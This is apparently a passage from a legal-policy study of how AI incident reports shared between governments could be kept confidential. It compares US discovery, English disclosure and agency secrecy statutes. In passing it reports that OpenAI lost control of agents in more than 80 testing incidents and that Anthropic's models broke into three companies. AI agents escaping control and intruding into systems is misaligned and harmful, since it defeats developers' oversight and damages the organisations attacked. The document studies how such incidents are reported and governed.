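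This makes sending a copy to Washington riskier than it appears from the records laws alone. If the Office had sent CAISI only a warning about the flaw, the hosting company would have had to seek the rest from the developer. The Office's objection to that request would have carried more weight, and the company could not have obtained the Office's analysis from the developer.

### Evidence for cases abroad

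People suing in other countries can also use American discovery. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a federal court order a person who lives or "is found" in its district to provide evidence for use in a foreign or international tribunal. An "interested person" can apply for the order. The court cannot compel evidence that a privilege protects.

The Supreme Court interpreted the section broadly in *Intel v. AMD* (2004). The chip maker AMD had complained about its rival Intel to the European Commission, and suggested that the Commission ask for documents Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Commission declined, so AMD asked a federal court in California for the documents. The Supreme Court held that a complainant can be an interested person, and that the Commission counts as a tribunal when it decides competition cases. It also held that a case need not be pending if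 one is within reasonable contemplation, and that the applicant can seek documents it could not have obtained under the foreign tribunal's own rules.

But the Court left the decision to the judge, who should consider:

- whether the person holding the evidence is a party to the foreign case, in which case the foreign tribunal can order production itself
- what kind of tribunal it is and whether it would welcome the help
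- whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence
- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

The Commission had told the justices that it did not want AMD's help, and when the case returned to California, the judge refused the whole request. In 2016, Qualcomm filed seven applications for evidence to use before the Korean competition authority. The authority opposed them, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused them all in its *Order Denying Applications for Leave to Obtain Discovery*.

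Section 1782 matters for AI because many leading developers are in California. If the hosting company were German and sued in Munich, where parties have much narrower rights to each other's documents, it could ask a judge in San Francisco for the developer's logs. It could not use Section 1782 to get CAISI's copy of the file, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Al Fayed v. CIA* (2000) that the federal government is not a "person" under that section.

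A company that builds products on someone else's model might also try to use section 1782 to get evidence for an AI Act investigation. The Act lets such companies complain to the AI Office, much as AMD complained to the Commission about Intel, and the Commission can impose fines that the EU's courts review. The Office therefore has a fair chance of counting as a tribunal, although no court appears to have decided this. If the Office told the judge it preferred to use its own powers, the application would probably fail.

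### Intelligence in an English court

The Binyam Mohamed case shows what English judges weigh when a foreign government objects to disclosure. It began with a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which requires someone involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information the victim needs to seek redress. The order is named after a 1974 case in which a patent owner obtained the names of importers from British customs officials.

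In 2008 Mohamed was at Guantánamo Bay and faced American charges. He argued that the evidence against him came from torture and that British files would support his account. The High Court found that British officials had become involved in the alleged wrongdoing by helping with his interrogation, and held that his lawyers should see the documents in confidence.

The dispute then turned to seven paragraphs of the court's own judgment, which summarised what the CIA had told British intelligence about his treatment. David Miliband, the foreign secretary, signed certificates claiming that publication would lead the United States to share less intelligence. The arguments for publication were that courts give their reasons in public and that the allegations were important, since officials of a democratic state had written the reports. The judges first left the paragraphs out because of the threat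 to intelligence sharing, but later changed their minds.

In *R (Mohamed) v Foreign Secretary*, the Court of Appeal upheld the decision to publish the paragraphs in February 2010. It accepted that ministers know more than judges about foreign relations, but held that the court must make the final decision. The paragraphs did not identify any agents or secret methods. An American judge had also recently accepted Mohamed's account in a public ruling, which left little of substance to keep secret.

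Without the American ruling, the foreign secretary might well have won. The case is therefore weak authority for publishing a foreign regulator's secrets, though it strongly supports the view that an English judge will examine an objection to disclosure rather than simply accept it. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could expect to keep an unfixed exploit secret but would struggle to protect a timeline that CAISI had already released.

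Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013. Section 17 prevents courts from making *Norwich Pharmacal* orders for information that comes from or relates to the intelligence services, or whose disclosure a minister certifies would be contrary to the interests of national security or Britain's international relations. A certificate could cover a report that AISI received from Brussels, even though AISI isn't an intelligence service, and a court could review it only on limited grounds.

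The Act also allows closed hearings in civil cases. The government shows the judge evidence that the other side cannot see, and a security-cleared lawyer represents that side's interests. Closed hearings are allowed only for material whose disclosure would damage national security, so the developer's training methods would probably not qualify.

Section 17 would matter little if the hosting company sued the developer in England. AISI received the file but was not mixed up in the attack, so the company would probably rely on the ordinary rule. That rule allows an order against someone outside the case whose documents are likely to affect it, if disclosure is necessary to deal with the claim fairly or to save costs. The government could oppose the order by claiming public interest immunity, and the judge would weigh the harm much as the judges did in Mohamed's case. In Australia, the strong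 exemption in the records law would not decide the outcome. A judge there would also weigh the harm, under a statute that lists damage to international relations among the reasons for secrecy.

English rules give the developer useful protection because a party that receives documents through disclosure can generally use them only for that case, unless someone reads them out in open court or the judge gives permission.

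British claimants have also been interested in what companies gave foreign regulators. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order of the Chair (Disclosure)* (2023), from a case against Qualcomm, defines an "FTC Production Set" as everything Qualcomm had produced to the US Federal Trade Commission. Once a company has assembled a set of documents for one regulator, litigants elsewhere can ask for that set without having to describe each document.

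### The Halifax cockpit recording

Secrecy for accident investigations has a much longer history in aviation, and *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022) was a test of how well a statute can protect that secrecy in court. An Air Canada aircraft hit the ground short of the runway at Halifax during a snowstorm in March 2015. Passengers sued the airline, the aircraft's maker Airbus and others, and Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording.

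Canadian law makes such recordings privileged, but a judge can order their release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and held the recording, argued that pilots would speak less freely if they knew lawyers might later listen to them. It also wanted to explain its objections to the judge in private, without the other parties.

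The judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording and ordered its production to the parties on strict conditions, because it could fill gaps in what the pilots remembered. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order, with two judges dissenting. The majority treated the pilots' privacy and aviation safety as serious interests, but held that a judge can order production if the recording is relevant, reliable and needed to decide the case fairly, without finding that a miscarriage of justice would otherwise occur. It also held that the Board had no right to make its arguments in private.

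The ruling is a warning to anyone drafting a law on AI incident reports. If judges may weigh a privilege against the needs of justice, they will override it in some cases, most likely when the protected record is the best evidence of what happened. The AI equivalent of a cockpit recording is probably the agent's log. A pilot can at least testify about a landing, but an AI company often has no other reliable account of what an agent did overnight. A legislature that wants to keep reports out of court whatever the need has to say so in the law and accept that some injured people will lose cases they should have won.

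The prospect of disclosure in court may also keep less information out of an AI agent's log than out of a pilot's account. The developer needs the log to run and improve the system, so it will usually exist whether or not lawyers can read it. An engineer writing an opinion on why the safeguards failed, however, can decide to leave things out.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

These rules may soon matter in a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports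 that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

California's complaint against OpenAI has already made some incident information public. OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general was allowed to use the investigation's findings and put them in a public court document. Officials in Brussels can now check whether OpenAI also told them about the incidents it had not made public.

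Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

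No court appears to have ruled on whether California, or another American litigant, could obtain what OpenAI told EU regulators, so the rest of this section is analysis.

California would request the reports from OpenAI, since state courts cannot order the AI Office or a federal agency to produce anything. The state's discovery rules are, if anything, broader than the federal ones. California courts also use the approach in *Aérospatiale*, as a state appeals court did in *American Home Assurance Co. v. Société Commerciale Toutélectric* (2002), so the Commission could write to the judge to object.

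*Payment Card* makes clear that the logs, messages and test records OpenAI already had would not be protected just because they were in a European file. California may already have many of them. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

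A judge could more easily go either way on the documents OpenAI wrote specially for the Commission. California's request for them is stronger than Kumho's, which failed partly because Kumho's case concerned a different market from the one the Commission was investigating. California and the Commission are both interested in the same break-in. California also claims that OpenAI deceived the public, so it would help the state to know whether the company was franker with a regulator. And because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, much of the information probably originated in the United States. A state enforcing its laws may also find it easier than a private company to persuade a judge that an important public interest is at stake.

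OpenAI's best argument is that California doesn't need the letters to Brussels because it can question the company's staff and read its records. The Commission could add that its inquiry is still open, since an open inquiry helped Hitachi in the flat-screen case. The Commission also has a statutory duty of confidentiality under Article 78 of the AI Act, which the vitamin makers couldn't show in their case.

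Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the Commission and others who apply the Act, and does not obviously forbid a company from handing over its own statements. Competition law is stricter. As *Discovery of European Commission Materials in U.S. Civil Antitrust Litigation* explains, a Commission regulation prohibits defendants from passing on material from the Commission's case files. Unless the procedure for AI investigations contains a similar ban, a judge could reason, as in *Qualcomm*, that production would not break European law.

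It may also matter whether OpenAI volunteered the information in each document or was required to provide it. OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in informally in July, and the vitamin makers lost partly because they had volunteered their information. Giving volunteered information less protection seems counterproductive if the aim is to encourage reporting, because a company that volunteers is freer to stay silent than one that must answer. But a judge deciding whether anyone promised secrecy will find more evidence in a formal request under the AI Act than in an early phone call or email.

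| What California might ask OpenAI for | Most useful precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, messages and test records that already existed | *Payment Card* | Production |
| The July notification | *Vitamins* | Uncertain, with production slightly more likely |
| Replies to the AI Office's requests for information | The flat-screen case | Uncertain, with refusal more likely while the inquiry is open |
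| Any formal findings that the Commission sends OpenAI | *Payment Card* | Refusal, at least until the Commission publishes a version |

The same analysis would apply to a lawsuit against Anthropic by one of the three companies its models broke into. The main difference is that a judge would be less likely to think the plaintiff could get the information another way, because a private plaintiff might not have an official investigation collecting evidence for it.

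The Commission has a better chance of preventing production if its letter identifies a conflict with EU law and a specific harm. Its letter in *Rubber Chemicals* did both, citing harm to a programme that depended on secrecy, while the judge in *Qualcomm* found no such conflict in the letters there. An AI Office that wanted to protect OpenAI's replies should cite the provision that production would violate, if there is one, and concentrate on the few pages whose release could damage its investigation. It would gain little by objecting to the release of logs, which California can get anyway.

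## Laws that protect foreign regulators' information in other fields

A letter of objection from the AI Office leaves the decision to the judge. In securities, consumer protection, medicines and aviation, Congress has made much of that decision in advance by passing statutes that let an American agency withhold a foreign regulator's documents from the public and, in some cases, from private litigants. Unlike a memorandum between two agencies, a statute can meet the conditions of Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. These statutes differ in what a foreign regulator must do to obtain protection and in when the protection ends.

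### Securities

Section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act protects records that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtains from its foreign counterparts. Congress added it in 1990. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Public availability of information* (2024), it works as follows:

1. The foreign authority determines in good faith that public disclosure of the records would violate the laws that apply to it.
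2. It represents this to the SEC.
3. The SEC obtains the records under a memorandum of understanding, or under another procedure it has authorised for administering or enforcing securities law.
4. Nobody can then compel the SEC to disclose the records, unless an exception applies.

The memorandum in step 3 need not be binding. It matters in court because Congress made it one of the conditions for protection.

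The words "in good faith" probably mean that American judges need only decide whether the foreign authority honestly held its view, without interpreting foreign law themselves. But an authority whose own law allows publication cannot honestly make the representation. If Congress copied this rule for AI, the AI Office could cite Article 78 of the AI Act for most of the invented file. AISI has no secrecy statute, so it would have to rely on the common law of confidence, which protects a developer's secrets much better than it protects AISI's own findings.

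The SEC cannot use the section to withhold records from Congress, or to disobey a federal court's order in a case that the United States or the SEC has brought. It has no such exception for private lawsuits, so an investor suing a company for fraud could not use a subpoena to get the foreign records from the SEC. The protection has no time limit.

Since 2010, under the same statute, the SEC also cannot be forced to disclose material from a foreign securities or law-enforcement authority if that authority represents in good faith that the material is privileged. The definition of privilege includes governmental privileges under foreign law. A similar clause for AI would do much to protect the Office's analysis of whether a fine would survive in court, the part of the invented file that American law protects least.

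The statute also lets the SEC give records to foreign recipients who show that they need the records and promise to keep them confidential. An American agency needs this kind of express permission under the Trade Secrets Act.

Most securities regulators exchange information under a multilateral memorandum that their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted in 2002. More than 120 authorities have signed it. The memorandum is not legally binding. Under its terms, a recipient may use information for the purposes in its request and for related enforcement, and needs the supplying authority's consent for any other use. If the recipient receives a legally enforceable demand for the information, it must notify the supplying authority before complying and assert any available exemptions and privileges.

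An applicant also has to show a panel of other regulators that its domestic law allows it to share information and keep what it receives confidential. Regulators that failed this test had to seek new powers from their legislatures before they could sign. Checking the law first seems better than signing and then discovering a conflict when a journalist requests a file. No AI agreement announced so far has such a test.

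In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally forbids financial regulators to disclose confidential information without the consent of both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns, and a breach is a crime. Because disclosure is illegal, the information is absolutely exempt from the Freedom of Information Act's disclosure duty, with no public interest test. Parliament has not passed a similar law for AISI.

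### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest of these protections, and it may already cover AI incident reports. Congress passed the *U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006* to help the FTC work with foreign agencies against spam, spyware and fraud. Under the Act, the FTC need not disclose "any material" it obtains from a foreign law-enforcement agency "or other foreign government agency" if that agency requested confidential treatment as a condition of providing it. The same applies if the agency set a use limitation that rules out disclosure.

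The foreign agency does not have to show that disclosure would break its own law. It also does not have to be a regulator, so AISI would qualify as easily as the AI Office. The protection overrides the Freedom of Information Act and "any other provision of law". It has the same exceptions as the SEC's protection, for Congress and for court orders in cases the government brings.

These words do not limit the subject to fraud or spam. If the AI Office had sent the invented file to the FTC instead of CAISI and made confidentiality a condition, then on a plain reading the FTC could withhold all four parts from the reporter, and the hosting company could not subpoena them from the FTC in its own lawsuit. An opponent would argue that Congress was thinking about consumer fraud and that the neighbouring clauses concern consumer complaints. No court appears to have decided the point for AI, but the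 plain reading looks stronger because Congress limited only the neighbouring clauses to complaints.

The FTC would also fit the EU's gateway better than CAISI, since it is clearly a regulatory authority. The SAFE WEB Act lets the FTC negotiate an international agreement, with the Secretary of State's approval, when a foreign law-enforcement agency has a legal basis for requiring one before giving the FTC material. The AI Office could cite Article 78(5) as that basis. The SAFE WEB Act's definition of such agencies includes multinational organisations of states with investigative powers, which describes the European Commission reasonably well.

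Sending incident reports to the FTC has three drawbacks. First, the FTC punishes companies, so a developer would probably be less willing to have its report go there than to a testing institute. Second, if the FTC sued the developer, a judge could order the FTC to produce the file, and *FTC v. Qualcomm* was a case of that kind. Third, the exemption names only the FTC, so if the FTC sent a copy to CAISI, whose engineers could make more use of it, CAISI would need its own ground for withholding it.

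The protection is also due to expire on 30 September 2027. The original Act was to last seven years. Congress extended it to 2020 in *Public Law 112-203* (2012) and to 2027 in *Public Law 116-173* (2020), and does not appear to have extended it again. When it expires, according to a note in the U.S. Code, the amended provisions will read as if the 2006 Act had never been enacted. The older text exempts only material that the FTC receives in an investigation, either through compulsory process or voluntarily in place of that process, so it would not normally cover a file sent by a regulator in Brussels.

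It is unclear whether foreign files that the FTC already holds would stay protected if the SAFE WEB Act expired. The cybersecurity statute of 2015 expressly continues to protect information shared before it lapses, but the SAFE WEB Act's expiry clause does not. A foreign agency that sends the FTC a sensitive file in the summer of 2027 would therefore risk losing that protection. If Congress let the protection lapse and later reenacted it, the new statute would also have to cite the Freedom of Information Act, as Congress has required of new confidentiality statutes since 2009.

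The rules for sending material abroad are much narrower. The foreign recipient must be a law-enforcement agency, show a genuine legal basis for keeping the material confidential, and certify that it will use the material only for official law-enforcement purposes. The investigation must normally concern fraud, deception or practices similar to those the FTC polices. The FTC's *Access Requests From Foreign Law Enforcement Agencies for Consumer Protection Materials* (2007) notes that the Act gives no authority to share antitrust material. AISI could therefore be ineligible to receive reports from the FTC, even if the reports it sends to the FTC are strongly protected.

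### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a statute that resembles the SEC's but covers less. Section 379 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code protects information about drugs from a foreign government agency on three conditions:

- The information concerns an inspection, an investigation or the possible need for one, or a drug with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
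- The foreign agency supplied it voluntarily, on condition that the United States not release it to the public.
- A written agreement between the two governments covers it.

The agreement must specify how long the protection lasts. If it does not, the protection ends after at most 36 months, although other exemptions, such as the one for commercial information, can still apply. The statute also does not allow the FDA to withhold the information from Congress or to defy a federal court order to release it, including one in a private lawsuit. A patient suing a drug maker could ask a judge to order the release of a European inspection report that the FDA could refuse to give a journalist.

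The statute covers only drugs. An AI system that reads scans would normally count as a medical device, so the statute would not protect a foreign report that such a system had misread a scan.

A separate regulation, *Communications with foreign government officials*, covers the FDA's products more generally. When a foreign counterpart volunteers trade secrets or investigation records, the FDA treats them as if its own staff had prepared them or a company had submitted them directly, so no one can argue that the information lost its protection by arriving through a foreign government. But a regulation can't add an exemption that Congress did not enact, so this one protects foreign information only as far as existing exemptions protect the FDA's own files.

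Under the same regulation, the agency can disclose a record to a foreign government without being obliged to disclose it to everyone.

To receive confidential commercial information from the FDA, a foreign agency must show in writing that it has authority to protect the information and must promise not to release it without the "sponsor's" permission. In its 2000 rule, the FDA described the sponsor as the person who created or submitted the information. The developer of an AI model has no comparable power over a report that the AI Office sends abroad.

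For trade secrets, the Commissioner of Food and Drugs must personally certify that the foreign government has the authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect them. According to the FDA, the Commissioner has certified the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Commission's health department and Britain's medicines regulator. This test considers the recipient's record as well as its law. It would help define "adequate", which Article 78 leaves undefined, although an AI institute founded in 2023 has had little time to build a record.

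The agencies then exchange confidentiality commitments, which the European Medicines Agency (2010) and the FDA extended indefinitely. In its commitment, the FDA promises to tell the Europeans about demands from courts or legislators, and about changes in American law that affect its ability to keep their information confidential. The commitment creates no legal rights. According to the FDA's published commitment, the EMA relies on the international-relations exemption in the EU's access regulation to protect the FDA's material. This exemption gives the EMA's promise a firm basis in law.

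The FDA's agreement with the EU did not cover individual member states. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that the FDA had to sign a similar commitment with each country before it could share unredacted inspection reports with that country's inspectors. An American AI agency that wanted to share information with national regulators in Europe might likewise need a separate commitment with each of the 27 member states.

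The regulation also lets visiting foreign scientists read confidential files at the FDA as part of a joint review. The FDA keeps physical control of the information, and the visitors promise in writing to keep it confidential and declare that they have no disqualifying financial interest. This is a precedent for letting foreign officials read exploit details without taking a copy.

### Air accidents

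Aviation comes closest to having an international system for sharing incident information. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates. Countries with a connection to the aircraft, such as the one where it was built, can send representatives. The National Transportation Safety Board, which represents the United States in foreign investigations, says the investigating country "controls the release of all information".

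The representatives may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without that country's consent. Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and investigators' opinions for other purposes, such as lawsuits. A country may release them only if its designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to this and future investigations. The Canadian court in *Carroll-Byrne* applied a similar domestic balancing test when it ordered production of the Halifax recording.

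These rules bind countries, but they did not exempt the NTSB from American records law. The conflict became serious after an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. Colombia led the investigation, but the NTSB had full access to the evidence. Anything in the NTSB's possession was open to a records request, so its staff avoided bringing accident information into their buildings. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments of 1996* (1996) concluded that this hampered the investigation.

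CAISI's engineers could likewise end up reading a foreign exploit on a borrowed laptop because records on their own computers are subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

Congress fixed the problem in 1996 with a rule, now in section 1114(f) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, that bars the NTSB and "any agency receiving information from the Board" from disclosing records about the NTSB's part in a foreign investigation. Unlike the FTC's exemption, the ban therefore still applies to copies held by other agencies. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and contains no exception for Congress or the courts, although a judge might still hesitate to read it as barring disclosure to both.

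The ban ends when the investigating country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first, and the NTSB must then release the records. That country can authorise earlier release, and the NTSB can use the information in safety recommendations at any time. The time limit makes the secrecy easier to accept, but if an investigation takes longer than two years, American law requires release even if the foreign government still objects.

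The same 1996 law also protects safety information that someone volunteers outside an accident investigation. If the NTSB finds that disclosing the information would discourage people from volunteering more, neither the NTSB nor any agency it shares the information with may disclose it. The Senate committee explained that airlines had been withholding data because they feared it would be published. A similar rule could suit near misses in AI, which developers often have no duty to report.

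### Nuclear safety

A treaty can require governments to protect one another's information without a matching statute, as the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety does. Under the convention, countries with nuclear power stations report on the stations' safety and review one another's reports. Article 27 preserves each country's right to protect information under its own law, including personal data, commercial secrets and details of physical security. If a country identifies information as protected when providing it, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which it was provided. The debates at review meetings are also confidential.

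The article is short, has no time limit, and combines secrecy with a limit on use in a single sentence. But it does not specify which domestic exemption applies, or what a government should do when a court orders it to produce the information. UK officials would still rely on the ordinary exemption for information from another state, with its public-interest test. An American agency could argue that the article counts as an Exemption 3 statute, like the Swiss and South Korean treaties on criminal cases. Those treaties took effect without legislation, but it is uncertain whether the article does.

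The convention also has an easier task than an AI agreement, because a government writes its own national report and can leave out anything it does not want others to read. An incident file is useful largely because it contains the details a government would leave out of such a report.

### Competition law

The International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994 is the strictest of these models. It lets the Justice Department and the FTC give foreign competition authorities evidence that American law would otherwise forbid them to share, but only under a formal mutual assistance agreement. The FTC's *Organization, procedures, and practice rules* notes that these agreements are open to public comment.

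The foreign authority must offer comparable help in return, and its laws must protect the evidence at least as well as American law does. It must also accept limits on use, return the evidence afterwards, and report any breach of confidentiality. If it reports a breach, the American agency must tell whoever supplied the evidence. The agency cannot share some material, including the filings that companies make before a merger.

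The American agencies may not violate the agreement by disclosing what they receive from foreign regulators. But an agreement cannot keep evidence from a defendant whom the government is suing if federal law entitles the defendant to it.

These safeguards would satisfy most developers, but the Act has produced only one agreement in 32 years, with Australia in 1999. One reason is that many countries would have had to change their own laws to offer the same help. Another is that the Act appears to require agreements to let the recipient use evidence for purposes other than competition law in some circumstances. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review antitrust law, concluded in 2007 that this had deterred other countries and recommended clarifying the Act.

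Agencies also found waivers easier to use than agreements. Merging companies want approval quickly, so they often waive confidentiality to let several authorities discuss the same evidence. A developer reporting an embarrassing incident has less to gain from a waiver, so an AI law as strict as the 1994 Act might leave governments with neither agreements nor waivers.

### The designs compared

The table covers protection for information that a country receives. "Private subpoenas" means demands from litigants other than the government.

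| Law | What triggers protection | What it covers | Demands it blocks | Duration | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 24(d) | The foreign authority represents that disclosure would break its own law, and the SEC obtained the records under a memorandum or approved procedure | Records from foreign securities authorities | Records requests and private subpoenas | No limit | Congress; court orders in cases the United States or SEC brings |
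| SAFE WEB Act | A foreign agency makes confidentiality a condition | Any material from a foreign government agency | Records requests and private subpoenas | Until the law expires on 30 September 2027 | Congress; court orders in cases the United States or FTC brings |
| Medicines, section 379 | Voluntary supply on condition of secrecy, under a written agreement | Specified information about drugs | Records requests | As agreed, or at most 36 months | Congress; any federal court order |
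| Air accidents, section 1114(f) | The NTSB takes part in a foreign investigation | Records about its participation | All, on a literal reading | Until the final report or two years after the accident | The investigating country's consent; safety recommendations |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 27 | A country identifies information as protected | Information provided under the convention | Depends on domestic law | No limit | None stated |
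| Antitrust Assistance Act | A mutual assistance agreement | Competition evidence | Any disclosure that would breach the agreement | Set by the agreement | Defendants in government cases |

An AI statute could follow the FTC's rule and protect information when a foreign body requests confidentiality, which it can do in one sentence. The SEC's rule requires an opinion on foreign law, which an institute without a secrecy statute may be unable to give. Requiring a written agreement, as the FDA's statute does, would let the American agency check in advance what it was promising, but would leave unprotected an urgent warning from a country that had not signed one. Congress could make an exception for emergencies.

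The statute could borrow the aviation rule's wording that extends protection to every agency that receives a copy. Without that wording, CAISI could not safely show the hypothetical file to the agency that warns hospitals about software flaws. A clause like the SEC's on foreign privileges would cover the AI Office's analysis, and a power like the SEC's to share records abroad would let CAISI lawfully send its own reports to Brussels.

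The existing statutes differ most on private lawsuits. Under the SEC's rule, the hosting company could not get the Office's file from CAISI, while under the FDA's rule, a judge could order CAISI to produce it. The company can still seek the original logs from the developer, which limits the harm it would suffer under the SEC's rule. The harm would be greater if the developer had lost or deleted those logs and the agency held the only copy.

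None of these statutes entitles the company that wrote a report to be notified when someone demands the foreign regulator's copy. The antitrust law's duty to report breaches of confidentiality comes closest, but it applies only after a breach. An AI statute could require the agency to notify the developer of any request or subpoena for the report, which would add little burden.

### Where the comparison fails

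All of these laws developed around exchanges between regulators. The FDA shares with officials who perform "counterpart functions", the SEC's statute names foreign securities authorities, and the FTC may send material only to law-enforcement agencies. Neither CAISI nor AISI is a regulator. A statute that protected information supplied by a "foreign AI regulator" would leave out AISI, and one that named only American regulators as recipients would leave out CAISI. Congress could define the covered bodies by their work, such as evaluating advanced AI models for a government, or let an official keep a list of them. A list is clearer, but someone has to update it when a government renames its institute, as the United States has already done.

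If a foreign securities regulator stopped trusting the SEC, both agencies could still compel companies in their own countries to produce information. AI institutes lack this power and depend more on their partners' trust, so they need legal protection for shared information more than agencies such as the SEC, which already have it.

Fixed time limits on confidentiality also suit AI incidents poorly. Two years after a crash, the details of how a part failed rarely help anyone cause another crash, and aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of the same type until its owner replaces the part. Nobody has a complete register of who runs a file-transfer program, so some organisations will still be using the unfixed version after two years, or after the FDA's 36 months, and the steps in the invented file would still work against them. The danger can last longer if the weakness is in an AI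 model that people have downloaded, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

An AI statute could instead end protection for exploit details once the agency finds that most users have installed a fix, and require the agency to review this every year. Officials would have more discretion than under a fixed date and could keep finding reasons to wait, so a requester should be able to challenge the agency's decision in court. Releasing the timeline of the incident is less dangerous than releasing exploit details, so protection for the timeline could have a fixed limit as short as aviation's.

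## How much of a shared report should stay secret

Congress could pass a statute keeping every page of a foreign AI incident report secret, and the FTC's existing protection comes close to that. Whether it should is harder to decide, and the answer differs between parts of a report.

### The argument for secrecy

People who want strong protection for shared reports usually rely on some version of this argument:

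1. Developers report incidents more fully when the law protects what they report.
2. If developers or authorities fear that a foreign recipient will disclose a report, they report or share less.
3. When they share less, other developers and governments repeat failures that they could have avoided.
4. So governments should keep shared reports secret.

There is very little evidence about AI for any of the premises, partly because few countries require incident reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, and 78 of them record no rule. The best evidence comes from aviation, particularly in Denmark.

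### What happened in Denmark

In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority additional information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

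In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously to require aviation staff to report incidents and to forbid the aviation authority to disclose the reports. Prosecutors cannot use a report against the person who filed it. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that staff get immunity only if they report within 72 hours, and that immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom-of-information law, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality can be punished.

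Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent in the first two years of Denmark's confidential reporting system, compared with the old system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Denmark's aviation authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, and many of these described a type of event that nobody had reported before.

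These numbers are good evidence that fear suppresses reports, but they don't show how much of that fear was about publicity. Parliament made reporting compulsory and removed the threat of punishment at the same time, and either change alone could have raised the numbers. Air traffic controllers care a great deal about punishment. Dutch police prosecuted three of them in 2000 over a runway incident at Schiphol airport, and Flight International cites what happened to Dutch incident reporting afterwards as evidence that prosecutions discourage staff from reporting.

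The fall in reports after 1997 is better evidence about secrecy, since it followed a release of documents. But it is one episode in a small country, and the people deciding whether to report were mostly individuals worried about their jobs, whereas at an AI company lawyers may decide what to report. The number of reports also doesn't measure how candid they were.

The Danish figures measure the effect of protection within Denmark, so they cannot show how pilots would have reacted if Denmark had sent their reports to a country with a weaker law.

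### Protection that did not produce reports

The American cybersecurity statute of 2015 is the main evidence against the first premise. It protects companies that share technical details of attacks with the government. While that protection was in force, the number of non-federal participants sharing information through the government's automated system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in late 2022 and fewer than 90 in late 2024, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026).

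The Internet Governance Project opposes the law, but the figures it cites come from government auditors. The auditors found that the amount of information shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. FedScoop reports that officials partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, while the auditors criticised the lack of a strategy for recruiting companies. The amount rose again in 2024, but 89 percent of the information came from one company.

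Legal protection isn't enough to persuade companies to share information if they get little in return. The Internet Governance Project argues that private industry groups now offer companies better information than the government does. An AI developer that reports to the AI Office may also wonder what it will learn from other developers' reports.

The statute lapsed temporarily on 1 October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025) quotes a former defence official who predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Congress has since restored the protection for short periods, but nobody appears to have published figures on how much sharing fell during the lapse.

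### Fear of disclosure abroad

Officials seem to share less information with recipients they expect to disclose it. The clearest evidence comes from the air crash near Cali, Colombia, after which American investigators avoided bringing Colombian evidence into their own offices because of American records law. The Danish accident board reacted similarly to a disclosure by another Danish body.

For AI developers, the evidence is mostly opinion. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) argues that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results widely. This is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents in July 2026, when no announced arrangement protected that information abroad. Both may have expected the incidents to become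 public anyway, so this is weak evidence of what a company would do if it thought it could keep an incident secret.

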